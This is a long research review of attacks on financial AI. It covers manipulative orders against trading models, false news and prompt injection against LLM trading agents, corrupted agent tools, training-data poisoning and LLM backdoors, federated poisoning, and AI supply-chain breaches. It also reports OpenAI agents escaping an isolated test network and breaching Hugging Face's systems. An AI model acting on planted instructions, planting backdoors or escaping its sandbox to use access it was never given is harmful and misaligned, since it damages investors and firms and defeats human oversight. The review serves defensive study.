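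The attack took place in a simulation based on records of Nasdaq trading from September and October 2019. The simulation added the attacker's orders to the recorded order book and counted each one as filled when a trade occurred at its price. The attacker could place only whole-share orders, worth at most $100,000 in total per attack.

Goldblum and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of trading in advance. For Ford, this attacker cut the plain neural network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2% with orders that averaged about $24,000 and 0.4% of the shares on the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut it by only 3.4 percentage points. Nvidia was much harder to attack, and its recurrent network lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Nvidia shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded in smaller numbers,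 so adding even one share was often too crude a change.

No real attacker could know the next minute of trading, as Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge, so they also calculated a reusable sequence of orders from past data and tested it on new Ford data. The orders made up about 1% of the shares on the order book. The sequence produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 11.9–40.5% of cases when used against a different type of model from the one used to create it. These cases include only those in which the model had originally been right and the attacker wanted a different answer. Since the models were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, the percentages are a poor guide to how often the attack would change a trading program's actions.

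The average cost to an attacker with full knowledge was less than $1, excluding fees, because prices rose about as often as they fell during the minute, so gains and losses on filled orders roughly cancelled out. A single attack could still lose money. The simulation replayed past trading, so other traders could not react to the attacker's orders. In a real market, they might trade against those orders, copy them or cancel their own.

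Some of the calculated orders sat at the edges of the order book, as spoofing orders often do, although nobody had programmed the attack to imitate spoofing. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models the order book and finds evidence that an order's effect falls quickly with its distance from the best price, but that orders placed well away from it can still have a significant short-term price impact. The model also picked out suspicious groups of orders, so an exchange could use this kind of research to catch manipulators.

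### How the two threats differ

The success rates of these experiments are not comparable. In Nehemya and colleagues' experiments, the model had two possible predictions, and they counted every case in which it gave the one they wanted, even if it would have done so without the changes to the data. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, the model had three possible predictions, and they counted only cases that it had predicted correctly before the data was changed.

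An attacker can mislead a trading model by altering its data feed or by placing orders in the market. Altering a feed requires a dishonest broker or a break-in, but the attacker can choose the numbers and need not risk money in the market. The altered prices reach only the people who use that feed, and they differ from prices elsewhere. Placing orders requires an account and some capital, and the orders reach everyone who follows the exchange's order book. Comparing feeds would not reveal these orders, because they are genuine, but they leave a record that leads back to the account.

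Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks made by placing orders suit only stocks that trade in low volumes, because in a busy market the order book may change completely before the attacker has finished. But Goldblum and colleagues had their best results with Ford, which traded much more heavily than Nvidia. They tested their attacks on a replay of past trading, which cannot show whether an attacker would keep up with faster firms, so the question remains open. Neither experiment established that a deceived model would place orders large enough to move the market.

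### Defences and their costs

A trader could try to detect and discard altered data. Nehemya and colleagues built two detectors under conditions that strongly favoured the defender, who knew the exact pattern the attacker would use. One failed to find the altered samples. The other found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be reliable, and both got worse as the weeks passed. A good detector has to model how prices normally behave, which is the same difficult problem that the trading model is built to solve. It also takes time to run, which a high-frequency trader may not have.

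False alarms would be a greater problem in practice than in this test, where 10% of the samples were altered. Suppose an attacker alters only one sample in 10,000, and a detector catches 90% of altered samples and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. The detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each altered sample, and a trader who stopped trading at every alarm would lose a lot of business.

Another defense is adversarial retraining, in which the defender creates altered samples, labels them with the correct answers and trains the model on them. When such samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%, but the model's accuracy on normal data also fell, from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the model lost around half of its advantage over guessing, which few traders would accept for partial protection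 against an attack the defender already knew about.

*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) applies a related idea to market makers, firms that continually offer to both buy and sell. It trains a trading program against a simulated opponent that changes market conditions, such as the trend in prices and how readily other traders accept the program's offers. This prepares the program for bad conditions, which is different from protecting it from false data.

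The simplest defence is to compare prices from several brokers and ignore any that disagree. This should work well against an attacker who controls one feed, but the trader has to pay for the extra data, and genuine feeds also differ because of technical faults and small delays. Nehemya and colleagues observe that regulators can compare feeds more easily because they can do it after the event rather than within milliseconds. Comparing feeds would not stop an attacker who places real orders. For that, exchanges need to look for manipulative trading patterns, and firms need to limit how much a program can buy or sell based on one forecast.

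Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tested many defences for financial AI only on simplified benchmarks. The results above share this limitation, and they come from small models and data from 2017 to 2019.

### Larger forecasting models

*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, extended the attacks to a newer model, a neural network called N-HiTS. Luszczynski trained it on up to ten years of daily prices for 360 companies in the S&P 500, using 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. With full access to the model, he could double the slope of its forecasts by changing each daily price by at most 2% of the stock's median price. Changes of up to 0.5% increased the slope by about 30%.

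The average forecasting error rose by only about 5% in the version of the attack that most changed the start and end of the forecast, so a firm that monitored only average error could miss a large change in the predicted trend. Luszczynski also trained detectors to recognise the altered data, but they were right only 52% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a 2% error in a closing price is a hundred times larger, relative to the price, than the changes Nehemya and colleagues made, and a trader could discover it by checking the price elsewhere.

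Many forecasters no longer train a model from scratch. They can download one already trained on data from many fields and apply it directly to their own. Attackers can download it too, which gives them white-box access. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on data that included electricity use, weather and sales, but no share prices. The effect of attacks that used the gradient varied widely between models. They increased TimesFM's error by up to about 50 times, and UniTS's by 6% to 146%. These figures are averages over weak and strong attacks, including changes that a person might well notice.

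Larger models were generally more vulnerable to attacks that used the gradient, but size made no consistent difference when the attacker could only send queries. A third model, TimeMoE, resisted gradient attacks but did worse against an attacker who tried changes and kept those that worked. A model that passes one kind of test may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that the most recent inputs usually influenced the forecast most. If this holds for share prices, an attacker might need to alter only the latest part of a data feed.

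### Are models easier to deceive in a crisis?

An attack would be more dangerous if models became more vulnerable when markets were already under strain. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) reports this effect in models that predict whether borrowers will repay loans, rather than in trading models. Baviskar divided consumer loans from 2014 and 2015 by the level of the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Loans from periods with a VIX below 15 counted as calm, and those from periods above 20 as stressed. She trained one model on each group and attacked both in the same way, using 2,000 test loans from each group.

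Her main measure was the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Before the attack it was 1.0 in both groups. The attack reduced it by 0.0446 in the calm group and 0.0877 in the stressed group:

0.0877 / 0.0446 = 1.97

Baviskar's other results don't support her general conclusion that stress nearly doubled the models' vulnerability. The share of correct predictions fell by 40.5 percentage points in the calm group and 38.2 in the stressed group. Expected losses rose by $334 per loan in the calm group and $320 in the stressed group, although she calculated these from the models' own altered predictions, not from money a lender would actually lose. When the models flagged the riskier half of borrowers, the share of defaulters they missed rose by 1.4 points in the calm group and 4.1 in the stressed group,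 but when they flagged only the riskiest tenth, the increases were almost equal.

The perfect scores before the attack are another reason for doubt. Real lenders can't predict defaults perfectly, so the data may have contained information that a lender would learn only after making the loan. The calm model was also built on about 65% more data, which could explain part of the difference. Baviskar used only one method of attack and does not claim to have shown that stress caused the effect.

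The nearest evidence suggests that trading models are harder to mislead in a falling market, since the attack by Nehemya and colleagues was least effective during the market fall of February 2018. But that attack was designed to make models predict a rise. Neither study tested whether a trading model is easier to push towards selling when prices are already falling.

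## False news fed to AI trading agents

A trading agent reads news as well as prices, so an attacker can try to mislead it by publishing a false story, without altering a data feed or placing an order. False stories moved share prices long before language models could trade. In two well-known cases prices fell quickly, although it is unclear how much of the selling came from automated traders.

### Two false reports that moved share prices

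On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The loss was just under 1% of the index, and prices recovered within minutes, after the AP and the White House denied the report.

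Many commentators blamed programs that scanned Twitter and traded on what they found. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but people at trading desks also saw the post, which came from a source they trusted. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many programs took part. They say the false post reached enough trading desks, quickly enough, to overwhelm the usual differences of opinion among traders.

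On 22 May 2023, an AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes & Detection* (Kurshan, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots promoted the image and verified news accounts reposted it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 80 points (roughly 0.25%) in four minutes but soon recovered.

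Kurshan and colleagues also write that AI systems that monitor social media detected the image and began betting on a fall in share prices, causing a downward spiral. They support this with no trading records. Showing who caused the fall would require records of which accounts sold and how each decision to sell was made. There is no evidence that whoever posted the image, or the AP report ten years earlier, was trying to deceive a trading program. Both cases show that false news can briefly move a whole market, but they are weak evidence about attacks on AI.

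### Agents with access to brokerage accounts

Individual investors can now let a language model trade for them. Wang and Saxena report that in 2026 the American broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect their accounts to AI agents from other companies. Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed with agent services, and American lawmakers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's stock market regulator, how it would supervise agent trading.

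Large trading firms that don't let agents make trading decisions are less exposed to this kind of attack, so for now it probably threatens mainly individuals. Wang and Saxena describe thousands of agents reading the same news under nearly identical instructions, but they give no figures for the number of agents or the money those agents control.

### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena tested what an attacker could do to an AI trading agent with only a public social media account. The attacker did not know the agent's model or instructions and had no money to trade with.

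The agent in their main experiment is a short program that calls GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, once for each decision. It receives prices and technical indicators for one stock, its current position and buying power, and some news. Its instructions tell it to follow price trends, and it replies with a decision to buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. Wang and Saxena first recorded its decisions on ordinary news for 15 US stocks. They then added one false item at a time and calculated

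attack success rate = trials with a changed decision / all trials

The researchers counted a change in either the action or the number of shares as a success, though 95% of successes were changes of action. When they repeated 150 decisions without adding anything, none changed, so random variation in the model's answers can't explain the results.

The study covered about 10,000 decisions. In its main comparison, false information changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 trials, and prompt injection did so in 14% of 3,000. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Excluding those, prompt injection changed the decision in 16% of trials. The gap makes sense because the agent's job is to trade on news, so false news can work without overriding its instructions, as a prompt injection must.

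Prompt injection may work better against other agents. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents built on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, using data on Bitcoin and four technology stocks from the first three months of 2026. They counted only days on which the team would not otherwise have made the decision the attacker wanted. Hidden instructions in social media posts produced that decision on 24–30% of those days, and false news articles did so on 19–22%. The difference was not statistically reliable, and the two attacks reached different agents in the team, but prompt injection did at least as well as false news in this test.

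The effect also depended heavily on the kind of false story. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a single concrete invented fact changed 79% of decisions, while vague claims that investors' mood had shifted changed 51%. Two invented reports about company executives changed the decision in every trial on all 15 stocks. Because repeated trials on the same stock are not independent, the researchers count this as 15 successes out of 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78–100%.

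In a separate test of 22 false events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted. Good news worked more often than bad in every matched pair. For example, a false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, and one of weak earnings changed 22%. Most of the agents owned no shares and planned to do nothing, so good news gave them a reason to buy, while bad news often left their plans unchanged. This makes the results less alarming about the risk of a crash, because an agent that owns no shares can add to the selling only if it is allowed to sell borrowed ones.

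### How the agent judges a story

Wang and Saxena then reworded false stories that had worked, keeping the central claim the same. Removing the named source from one story lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%, as did removing the words that signalled urgency. Adding a warning that the report was unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%. The length of the story made little difference.

They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and does not verify the claim. It could not have verified the claim anyway, because it could not open a company filing or search for a second report. A human reader also relies on such signs at first, but may then call someone or wait for confirmation.

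There is less evidence for this conclusion than for the 62% figure. Each story in the wording test was about one company, with five trials for each version, and the fall from 100% to 0% comes from a single story. Wang and Saxena also cite an experiment by other researchers on a related task, forecasting events, that had a different result. The claimed publisher of a planted article did not change its effect on the language models.

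When the researchers put a false story about one company into the news for another, it changed only 7% of the agent's decisions, mostly those about technology companies in related businesses. An attacker would therefore need a separate story for each company, which limits how many stocks one post can affect but not how many agents might act on it. False news about the whole economy could get around this limit. The one event of this kind in the study, a surprise in official economic data, changed 49% of decisions.

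Even with 240 other headlines in the feed alongside the false one, the attack succeeded in every trial. However, the other headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false story. In a real market, the company would probably deny a serious false report, and Wang and Saxena did not test how the agent would respond to a denial.

### Other models and other starting positions

Wang and Saxena tested whether better models resist false news by running five of their most effective attacks on five stocks with three OpenAI models. Two of the attacks used invented facts and one used false technical indicators.

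| Model | Invented facts | False technical indicators | Average of all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

The larger GPT-4o could check the false indicators against the real ones it had received, but it had nothing to check an invented fact against. GPT-5, which works through a problem before it answers, did better against invented facts and worse against false indicators. These comparisons use little data, and the column on indicators covers only one attack and five stocks. The attacks had also worked well on GPT-4o-mini beforehand, so 45% is not an estimate of how often false news in general would deceive GPT-5.

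Most of the models in the study are small or old, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Wang and Saxena argue that individual traders would realistically choose a small model because it is cheap and fast, and news loses its value within seconds or minutes. But an investor who connects an existing AI assistant to a brokerage account may well use a stronger model.

Most of the tests probably understated the effect of the attacks, because the researchers put the false item in a separate block labelled as adversarial. When they presented it as an ordinary headline instead, it changed 46–72% of decisions by four models from three companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every labelled item but changed its decision in 46% of trials without the label. This test used 12 of the most effective stories and only three stocks.

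The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. False technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but 12% when it was about to buy. In a separate test, no attack changed the decision of an agent that already owned the stock. This agent planned to sell even without an attack, so another reason to sell could not change its decision, and the researchers do not treat the result as evidence that the agent can resist attacks. The average success rate varied between stocks, from 34% to 87%.

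### From a changed decision to a loss

A changed decision does not necessarily cost the victim money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks with a $10,000 account that could borrow another $10,000. A single false news item left the account slightly richer on average, by $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 richer on average, mostly because of one stock, but also exposed it to larger falls in value along the way. Repeated false bad news cost it $309.

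*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of decisions an attack changes is a poor guide to the losses it causes. It tested a program that makes small misleading changes to real news and learns from a trading agent's reactions which changes work. The program also alters the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an attacker who can only post news could not do. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the program changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%), but the agent's return fell only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three rival methods changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%.

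Na and colleagues calculated how an attack that changed one day's decision affected a $100,000 portfolio. For false news, the median effect of a successful attack was zero, often because the changed decision left the portfolio's holdings unchanged. By contrast, Wang and Saxena describe an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues that altered one day's headlines in ways designed to be invisible to readers. The largest effect found was a cut of 17.7 percentage points in a trading system's annual return.

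The size of the victim's order matters more to the rest of the market than the victim's profit, because a purchase pushes the price up whether or not the buyer makes money. In Wang and Saxena's repeated attacks, each item of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares. That amount depended on the $20,000 they had given it to trade with, and the test replayed past prices, which the agent's orders could not move.

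### Corrupting the agent's tools and records

An attacker who gets inside an agent's system can do more than publish false stories. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, corrupted one part of a trading system at a time and replayed a month of trading in about 100 stocks, starting with $5,000. They tested a flexible agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, and a fixed-sequence agent, which always analyses the market, decides and trades in that order. Their results show the return over the month:

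| Corrupted part | Flexible agent: normal | Flexible agent: attacked | Fixed-sequence agent: normal | Fixed-sequence agent: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% | 5.26% | not reported | 5.83% |
| Instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Stored record of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings shown to the agent | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own holdings. The attack made the fixed-sequence agent's system always show that the agent owned a stock, so it kept selling. Because it was allowed to sell borrowed shares, it built up a bet on falling prices more than six times the size of its capital, and it lost money when prices rose. The attack on the flexible agent made its system show that the agent owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. It made more money than usual because the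 stock went up, but took much more risk than its operator intended.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the agent's price tool with one that falsely reported a crash of about 60% in two stocks. The agent spent 78% of its cash on them and sold everything when the false prices recovered the next day. On the third day, it acted as though it still owned shares it had sold.

They suggest that the fixed-sequence agent partly resisted the false news, since its return of 5.83% was close to normal. But the same agent returned about 1% without an attack in their other tests, and they report no run in which it received real news. The comparison therefore can't show how much the false news affected it.

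These attacks require access to each victim's system, while a false post can affect any agent that reads it. The attacks that require access are also easier to prevent. A separate program that checked the agent's holdings against the broker's records and refused orders above a fixed limit would have reduced the fixed-sequence agent's losses.

### Why the text of a story is not enough

A filter that inspects only the words of a news item can catch clumsy fakes and hidden instructions, but it can't reliably detect a good fake. A false report of an executive's arrest can contain the same words as a true one. The difference lies in whether the arrest happened, and nothing in the text settles that. If true and false reports of this kind look alike to the filter, then

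P(blocked | false) = P(blocked | true)

If 100 such reports arrive and five are false, a filter strict enough to block four of the false ones would also block 76 of the 95 true ones. An investor who uses an agent to react quickly to important news would lose most of that benefit.

Signs of credibility, such as named sources and urgency, influenced Wang and Saxena's agent, but real breaking news has them too. Removing them would make the agent miss true reports as well as false ones. To tell them apart, a defence needs information from outside the text, such as who published the story, whether independent sources agree, or whether the story fits price movements.

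### Checking a story with more agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, which could in principle check each other. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team, using one attack of each of five types on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
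| Three analysts report to a coordinator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

Debate among the analysts did not help, because they repeated the false story to each other until it looked like a shared conclusion. In the most successful arrangement, the coordinator compared the story with the other analysts' reports and passed on a more cautious summary. The story still appeared in an earlier agent's report in every trial, but the trader usually did not act on it.

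The researchers also checked whether these teams seemed safer only because they traded less. When they compared each team with its own decisions on ordinary news, the rates were 84% for the debate team, 31% for the chain with a risk reviewer and 10% for the team with a coordinator. Without an attack, the coordinator team traded on only one stock in eight, so this check could have missed a small difference in how readily it traded.

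Na and colleagues found less protection in a similar arrangement, in which three analysts report to one agent that decides. With GPT-4.1, false news meant to cause a sale succeeded on 6% of the days that counted, and false news meant to cause a purchase succeeded on 24%. With Qwen3, a Chinese model, the rates were 17% and 67%, though the 67% is based on only 45 cases. The 9% in Wang and Saxena's test is therefore not a reliable estimate for teams with a coordinator in general.

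With GPT-4.1 and a majority vote among the three analysts, false news caused an unwanted sale on less than 1% of days but an unwanted purchase on 44%. At least one of the other analysts often already favoured buying, so the attacker needed to change only one vote. When false news reached two of the three analysts, the rate rose to 69%. Voting works best when the voters use different sources and rarely make the same mistake.

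In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how team structure affected the returns of AI trading systems exposed to false news. They added false, negative posts about Apple to the social media that the systems read during November 2021. The posts reduced returns by 5.2–6.2 percentage points for a single agent, 0.6–4.4 points for a team with one coordinator, and 0.3–2.4 points for a team with two. These reductions generally grew as the share of false posts rose from 15% to 75%. The researchers assumed, without testing, that an attacker could get the posts to the agents, and their results come from one stock in one month.

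### Checking prices and sources

An agent can compare a story with recent prices. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of price history, including what had followed similar periods in the past, the attack success rate fell from 26.67% to 18.33%, a difference of five decisions out of 60. Past prices are also little help in judging reports of a sudden event, which is when false news is most likely to seem urgent.

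An agent could also check where a story came from, for example by trading only on announcements that a company has filed with a regulator or signed electronically. This would exclude invented stories from unknown accounts, but also true reports that journalists publish before the company does. A signed statement could still be false, since a signature only identifies the sender. The false report of 2013 came from the AP's real account, so a program that checked only the source would have accepted it.

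Requiring a second, independent source would have helped in that case, because no other news agency could confirm the explosions. But an attacker can post the same story from several accounts, and news sites often copy each other, so a count of matching reports is weak evidence that a story is true. Waiting a few minutes for confirmation is also impractical for traders who hope to profit from being first, though not for long-term investors.

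Wang and Saxena also suggest limiting how much an agent may buy or sell in response to one unconfirmed story. The agent could still react to news, but a false report would do less damage if the agent accepted it. They tested neither this limit nor checks on sources, so their experiments don't measure how much either would reduce the harm or how many profitable trades it would prevent. In an earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading agents, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

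## Poisoned training data and compromised AI suppliers

Attackers poison training data weeks or months before the poisoning has any effect, and the error lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model. False news and altered prices, by contrast, affect a trained model's decisions one at a time.

Because of the delay, the attacker has to guess what will be useful once the model is in service, unless a backdoor lets them choose later when to act. The delay also gives the defender time to inspect the data and test the model. But if the defender misses the poisoning then, the cause is hard to trace. A firm that stores its model's inputs can examine the one that caused an error in an evasion attack, but after poisoning that input may be genuine, and the cause may lie among millions of old records, perhaps at another company.

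### How a fraud model learns to pass a chosen pattern

Suppose a bank's fraud model scores each kind of payment by its history:

score = payments recorded as fraud / all recorded payments of that kind

The bank blocks any kind of payment that scores 50% or more. Its records contain 100 payments of one unusual kind, 80 of them recorded as fraud. Each month, someone with access to the records gets another 20 fraudulent payments of this kind recorded as honest, and the bank retrains the model.

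| Model | Recorded as fraud | Recorded as honest | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 80% | Block |
| After month 1 | 80 | 40 | 67% | Block |
| After month 2 | 80 | 60 | 57% | Block |
| After month 3 | 80 | 80 | 50% | Block |
| After month 4 | 80 | 100 | 44% | Pass |

The model's decisions don't change for three months, and then it passes every payment of this kind. If the bank handles a million payments a month, the 80 false labels make up 0.002% of the records from those four months, so average accuracy barely changes. Payments that the model wrongly passes can then add more false labels.

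A real model weighs many features together and would rarely switch so neatly, but the example shows why a large database offers little protection. Records of other kinds of payment contain no evidence about this kind, so the attacker needs just over 60 false labels whether the bank holds a million records or a billion.

### Experiments on financial data

In one experiment that Zeng and colleagues review, researchers changed 5% of the labels on insurance claims at random, and the share of fraudulent claims that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. The drop may have been so large because fraud is rare. If 600 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, swapping the labels of 250 fraudulent and 250 honest claims changes 5% of all labels but labels 42% of the known frauds as honest.

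Another experiment targeted models that forecast stock and futures prices. The attacker used a simulation of past trading to choose which training examples to corrupt. Swapping the "buy" and "sell" labels on 10% of the examples increased trading losses by more than 130%.

Both attacks require changing a large part of a firm's training data, so the attacker would probably be an insider or a dishonest data supplier. The trading attack should be the easier of the two to discover. A firm can use a second price record to recalculate labels based on price movements, but it often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer reports it.

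Zeng and colleagues also classify an experiment on natural gas prices as poisoning. In it, small changes to a forecasting model's inputs produced false spikes and dips on chosen dates. But the model itself did not change, so the experiment is better evidence about evasion.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

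The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest received about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 20 times as many as the smallest would normally need. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor reliably in any model. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. For the largest models, those documents made up a tiny share of the training text:

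420,000 tokens / 260,000,000,000 tokens = 0.00016%

As in the fraud example, this is probably because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The backdoor in this case made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents therefore can't rely on a large number of clean ones to offset a few poisoned ones.

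The study's findings are limited because its largest models were small by commercial standards and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes in its own account of the study that backdoors that produce unsafe code or bypass safety rules were harder to plant in earlier research. The study also did not test financial behaviours, such as approving a loan or selling a share.

The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors planted in initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. Earlier studies of how long backdoors last have had mixed results.

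Even a backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish could matter in finance. If several banks' models shared it, one public document containing the trigger could make all of them fail when they process it. The banks would lose a service at the same time, although the attacker could not control what they bought or sold.

### Poisoning a model that several banks train together

In federated learning, the central server combines updates from several institutions without seeing the data behind them, and it often discards updates that look extreme. An attacker can avoid this filter by sending updates of normal size that always shift the model in the same direction. Over many rounds these shifts add up, while random errors partly cancel out.

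One such attack, PoisonedFL, reduced models to the accuracy of random guessing on five standard test sets, despite defences designed to limit the influence of bad updates. Another attack, ScaleSign, imitates the statistical properties of legitimate updates. In a test on small photographs of everyday objects, it succeeded in 98.23% of cases against a defence that checks those properties.

The experiment closest to banking used two sets of loan data, one from the American lender LendingClub. Two institutions held different information about the same borrowers, and only one knew who had repaid. The other, the attacker, worked out likely outcomes from the signals it received during training and planted a backdoor without changing any labels. When the trigger was present, the model made the attacker's chosen decision in more than 90% of cases, and it performed normally otherwise. The method depends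 on one outcome being much rarer than the other, as default usually is.

Banks that train a model together know who the other members are, so an outsider who wanted to plant a backdoor in the model would first have to recruit an employee at one of the banks or take over its systems. If the attack succeeded, every member's copy of the model would contain the backdoor, and expelling the bank it came through would not remove it.

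### From public data to a bank's own application

Most banks that use language models did not build them. Consider a program that summarises borrowers' accounts for a bank's credit staff. An attacker could interfere at six points, with different results:

- Public data: the attacker can publish text in the hope that a model developer will collect it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The attacker can't be sure that the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect.
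- Pretrained model: someone with access to the developer's systems can alter the training or the finished parameters, and products built on the model may inherit the fault.
- Model repository: the attacker can replace a genuine model or upload a sabotaged one for others to download. Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025), in *Generative AI in Financial Institution*, describe a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers put a subtly sabotaged language model on a public repository.
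- Software library: altered code runs with the permissions of the program that uses it. The attacker may be able to steal passwords or customer records without touching the model.
- Cloud interface: this is the connection through which the bank sends questions to a model on a supplier's computers. Whoever controls it can read the questions, change the answers or stop the service.
- The bank's application: the attacker can change its instructions, its stored documents or its limits on what the model may do. The damage starts at one bank, but the attacker has precise control over it.

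Poisoned public text could reach the most firms but gives the attacker the least control. A compromised library or cloud interface is more worrying because it could give the attacker both wide reach and precise control, especially when many firms depend on the same supplier.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a major repository of models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI (2026) has confirmed their role. They were supposed to stay on an isolated network, but according to Forlini (2026), they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and delivering software packages.

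According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers got in through a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and ran their code on one of its computers. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved into other internal systems. They entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

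*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) summarises the company's later technical report. The agents reached an internal database, groups of production computers and a few source-code repositories, and obtained permission to change files. Security controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

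Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. It verified that its published software was clean, and its later investigation found no unauthorised changes to that software. The company made these findings itself, working with outside forensic specialists, and they cover only the systems and records examined.

The agents also don't seem to have been trying to sabotage anything. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to solve the test. Forlini reports that, according to an employee who helped write Hugging Face's report, the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. So the unaltered models are weak evidence that the repository could have stopped an attacker who meant to change them.

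After the breach, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work because the records contained real attack commands. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A bank that plans to use a supplier's model to investigate attacks could have the same problem during an emergency.

### Altered and fake software packages

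Attackers have also altered widely used AI software. In December 2024 they interfered with the automated build process for Ultralytics, an open-source image-recognition library, and published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The malicious code in the first altered packages did not appear in the project's public source code, so a bank that reviewed the source would have missed it.

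An attacker can also upload a new malicious package and wait for people to install it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), drawing on research by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes a package on Hugging Face whose name suggested a privacy tool but which contained software that could give outsiders access to the victim's computer. The same attackers seem to have operated on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, but nobody has confirmed who they were.

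The flaw in Artifactory was different because it was in a tool that companies use to manage packages from outside. Companies install such a tool partly for safety, but its flaws can give attackers a way through their defences. The release notes for a repaired version list eight separate vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026).

These cases show that attackers can reach AI suppliers and the people who download from them. But the cases involved stolen access, malicious software and borrowed computing power. The evidence that poisoning can change a financial model's decisions still comes from experiments.

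### Defences along the supply chain

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. This helps only defenders who can inspect them. A developer can search its training data, but a bank that rents the model can usually test only the model's answers.

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. In the fraud example, this record could show that one account had marked all 80 payments as honest. The bank could also give customers time to dispute a payment before using it for training, although the model would then learn about new kinds of fraud more slowly. Provenance helps less when a trusted source supplied the false data.

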